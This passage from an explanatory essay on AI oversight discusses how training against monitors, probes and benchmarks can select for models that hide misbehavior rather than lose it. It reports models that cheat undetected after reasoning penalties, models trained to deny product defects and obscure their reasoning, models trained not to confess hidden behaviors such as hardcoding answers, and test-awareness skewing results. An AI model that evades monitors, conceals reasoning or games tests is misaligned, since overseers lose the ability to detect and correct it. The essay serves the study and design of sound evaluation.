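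Repairs can also select for misbehavior that a monitor misses. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that this happens when developers patch only the problems the monitor finds, or use its results to choose training methods. OpenAI has raised the same concern about patching training environments, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). At that time, OpenAI had found no evidence that the effect occurs in practice.

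A whole field can optimize against a published test. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) describes how developers promote models that do well on widely cited tests and then build the next ones to do better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the result adaptive overfitting, in which information about a benchmark leaks into decisions about a model even if no test question enters its training data.

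Selecting checkpoints by their test results usually optimizes against the test much less strongly than adding a penalty to training. Choosing one of ten checkpoints conveys at most about 3.3 bits about the test, while a penalty can influence all of a model's weights at every training step. But a development team may make hundreds of such choices, and few teams count them.

### What each check would come to reward

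Optimizing against any check for hidden behavior could favor models that have lost the behavior. It could also favor models that pass the check without having lost it, even if no model plans to.

| Check | What optimization could reward instead of real loss | Sign that might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral tests | Good behavior only where a prompt resembles the tests | More cheating in ordinary use or on tests written later |
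| Relearning | Slow return with the examples and settings the developer used | Faster return with other examples, or slow learning of harmless habits |
| Fresh probes | Activations that one kind of probe cannot separate | Another kind of probe still works |
| Interventions | Cheating that no longer depends on the directions tested | A different kind of intervention still changes the cheating rate |
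| Capability cost | High scores on the tasks measured | Losses on hard tasks that nobody measured |

Behavioral tests already have this problem to some extent. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of behavioral alignment tests. Developers can easily weaken the capability check by accident, because almost all of them reject model versions that score badly on general benchmarks.

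A result that looks too clean can be a warning. If a fresh probe separates supplied programs with an AUROC of 0.90 in the model that never cheated but only 0.60 in the suspect model, losing the habit of cheating does not explain the gap, because the model that never cheated also lacks that habit. Training may have damaged what the probe reads, possibly for reasons unrelated to hiding.

### When training on a test can pay off

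Keeping every test out of training is not always the best policy. The chance that a passing model is aligned depends on how many models were aligned to begin with as well as on the test:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training on a test may make the test less accurate but still raise the share of aligned models enough to compensate. The last two rows of this table use invented figures.

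| Use of the test | Aligned share before testing | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned share of passing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| In training, models no better | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| In training, models somewhat better | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| In training, models much better | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, the test has become useless as a test, but the developer is still better off. This could happen if the test is hard to fake early in training, when the model is weak, and so steers the model toward good habits that last. By the end, the model may be able to fake the test but no longer tend to do so.

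Whether to keep a test out of training also depends on how many training runs the developer can do. If they can do only two and keep the test out of both, there is a 67% chance that neither model passes. Training on the test may then be better than releasing a model that failed it.

The developer cannot tell which row applies from the test used in training. Nearly every model passes in both the second row and the last, although the share of aligned models is 10% in one and 60% in the other.

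### The dispute over training on internals

Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's output, not on any technique for examining how the model arrives at it, because they need those techniques to find out that the model is misbehaving. Mowshowitz cites OpenAI's finding that penalizing flagged reasoning helped at first, but that with further training the model cheated in ways the monitor missed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar recommendation more mildly in a 2026 issue brief, which advises developers, all else being equal, not to train a chain of thought to "look nice".

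Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, thinks objections to training on internals single them out unfairly. All training pushes a model toward an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Most people accept training on a model's behavior but reject training on its reasoning, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why internals should be off limits. Using internals may also make some goals easier to specify, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching.

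Nanda also argues that a detector used in training can work even if it is possible to evade, because training tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward. If solving the task honestly is nearly as rewarding as cheating, the detector only has to make evasion less attractive than honesty. It has to withstand far more optimization pressure when cheating is the only way to do well.

In a comment, the researcher Bronson Schoen replied that the real issue is keeping a detector that isn't used in training. A developer who trains on behavior can still read the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still examine internals. After training on internals, there may be nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answered that there are several ways to examine internals. If linear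 probes stop working, nonlinear probes or tools that translate activations into words may still work.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes training on some detectors and saving others for evaluation, and tentatively argues that training on many strong and varied detectors may be safe. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could not use its reasoning to evade an output monitor and a reasoning monitor at the same time. When a monitor finds a cheat, the essay prefers targeted responses to plain penalties, such as closing the loophole or turning the case into a general principle and training on that. In the comments, critics objected to its suggestion that enough variety might make a held-back detector unnecessary. They argued that without one, a developer cannot tell whether training produced good behavior or better hiding.

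Training can also make hiding less common. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and to obscure its reasoning about them. After 700 steps of training for monitorability, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of the cases with one, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% of cases with a defect to under 2%. So obfuscation can be reversible, at least in a model that researchers had deliberately taught to conceal things.

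Nanda's argument is a convincing case for research, since nobody yet knows how quickly each tool breaks. It does not show that a company can safely use these methods on a model it plans to release. To do that safely, the company would need a check that it had kept out of training and had good reason to think still worked.

### What the updated probes leave open

Nanda worries most about training that keeps refitting its probe. If the probe stays frozen during training, an evaluator can probably fit a new one afterward that works. Repeated refitting trains the model against any probe that could detect the property, and Nanda expects that enough of this training will eventually make probing fail.

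That did not happen in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where training against updated probes improved behavior and fresh probes still worked. This is good evidence that refitting does not always ruin probes quickly. But the harmfulness training lasted only 50 steps and the honesty training only 30, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimization would do.

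The fresh probes were also similar to the ones in the training loop, because the researchers fitted them to the same examples they had used to refit the probes during training. A fresh probe was in effect the next probe in the series, so its success is weak evidence about whether a different kind of detector would succeed.

Tests on other data partly address this. On datasets used in neither training nor the main evaluation, the fresh probes' AUROC stayed within 0.02 of the original models', which ranged from 0.95 to 1.00. However, these tests used the same kind of linear probe, and the researchers reported the best layer each time, which tends to inflate the scores. When they refitted probes from scratch after every step, some later layers became harder to read, though most layers remained readable. This may be an early sign of the damage Nanda predicts.

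### Dividing up the checks

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding before training which checks will supply the training signal, which will guide development, and which few will stay unused until the end.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used such a division. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten problems, including deception and reward hacking. For each problem, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers then chose whichever leading method did best on another benchmark, which the agents had never seen. Finally, they tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. Neither the agents nor the researchers used the audit's result to choose a method.

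The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten problems, and the chosen methods improved the audit results in almost every comparison. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Chen and colleagues note that a winning score is biased upward because it is the best of about 150 noisy results.

A check's role can change from one experiment to the next. In a further run on larger models, the agents spent a week directly optimizing scores from Petri audits. Better Petri scores in that run show that the agents succeeded at their task, but are no longer independent evidence that the models improved.

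For the coding model, the division might look like this.

| Role | Checks | When to use them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Visible tests, text monitor | Throughout training |
| Development | One set of held-out tests, fresh probes, general benchmarks | As needed, with a record of every use |
| Final | Held-out tests from a separate team, relearning, programs from limited ordinary use | Once, after the developer has chosen a version |

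Relearning is a good final check because it takes a lot of work and repeating it often gives little benefit. Checks that take less work are better during development, when the developer will want frequent results.

### Finding checks that do not fail together

A final check is useful only if training against the other checks has not damaged it too. A proposed experiment would measure this damage, starting with several detectors and models known to have hidden behaviors. Researchers would train the models against one detector, then measure how much the behavior declined and how much worse the other detectors became at catching what remained. Repeating this with each detector would show which ones fail together. These invented AUROCs illustrate a possible result.

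| Detector | Before training | After training against text monitor A | After training against the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Text monitor B | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Fresh probe | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

In this case, a fresh probe would work well as a final check on a model trained against monitor A, where monitor B would not. The experiment would need an independent behavioral label to confirm that the behavior really occurs in the outputs the AUROCs describe. It would also need models trained with an unrelated penalty as controls.

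The nearest existing data come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as hardcoding answers to impossible coding problems. They then trained the models not to confess when questioned. The milder training had the models imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the stronger training also penalized confessions. An AI investigator with various tools then tried to identify each model's hidden behavior.

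Among models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, the stronger training affected some tools much more than others. With a tool that had the models continue plain text outside the usual chat format, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of attempts after the milder training and 82.6% after the stronger training. On average, tools that read or changed internal states raised the investigator's success rate by 6.7 points after the milder training but lowered it by 3.5 points after the stronger training. Nobody had trained the models against those tools, so training them to resist one kind of questioning may also have made the tools less effective.

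But every model had some training against confessing, so the comparison does not show how well the tools worked before that training. The researchers had also refined their tools on 12 of the models, all from the milder group, and included those 12 in the results. This may explain part of the gap.

### Logging and retiring checks

Each time developers use a check, they should log the model version, the result and the decision that followed. They should log informal looks too, because a developer who glances at a final test and then changes the training data has used the test for development.

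The log should also cover accidental use. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, to its training signal, apparently because the company had not decided whether to avoid this. The log should include even rare exposure. In a hypothetical case from Redwood Research, a grader scores 1.5% of training episodes and penalizes remarks about misaligned goals in 0.1% of those, or about 1 in 67,000 of all episodes. A record of what the grader saw could reveal these penalties, which a general monitorability score would miss.

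The developer should decide in advance what to do if a model fails the final check. If the developer discards the model and tries an idea chosen before seeing the result, the check keeps most of its value, as in MacDermott's example. The developer still needs to limit the number of attempts. If every attempt produces a model that cheats and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%. Millidge suggests a stricter rule, which is to end the whole process if a model fails a check that nobody has trained against.

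If the developer studies a failure on the final check and changes the training to fix it, that check becomes a development check. The next version needs a new final check, preferably written by people who did not work on the fix. Replacing the old test questions with similar ones may not be enough, because the fix may have worked only for that kind of question.

A final check stays useful longer if the developer keeps it secret. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping some tests private, refreshing them regularly and treating every benchmark as temporary. Publishing a test adds it to the text that later models may learn from. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* points out that this text already contains a lot of material about evaluation and monitoring. After a check's final use, the developer can publish it or move it into development, where it can still catch models that fail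 it.
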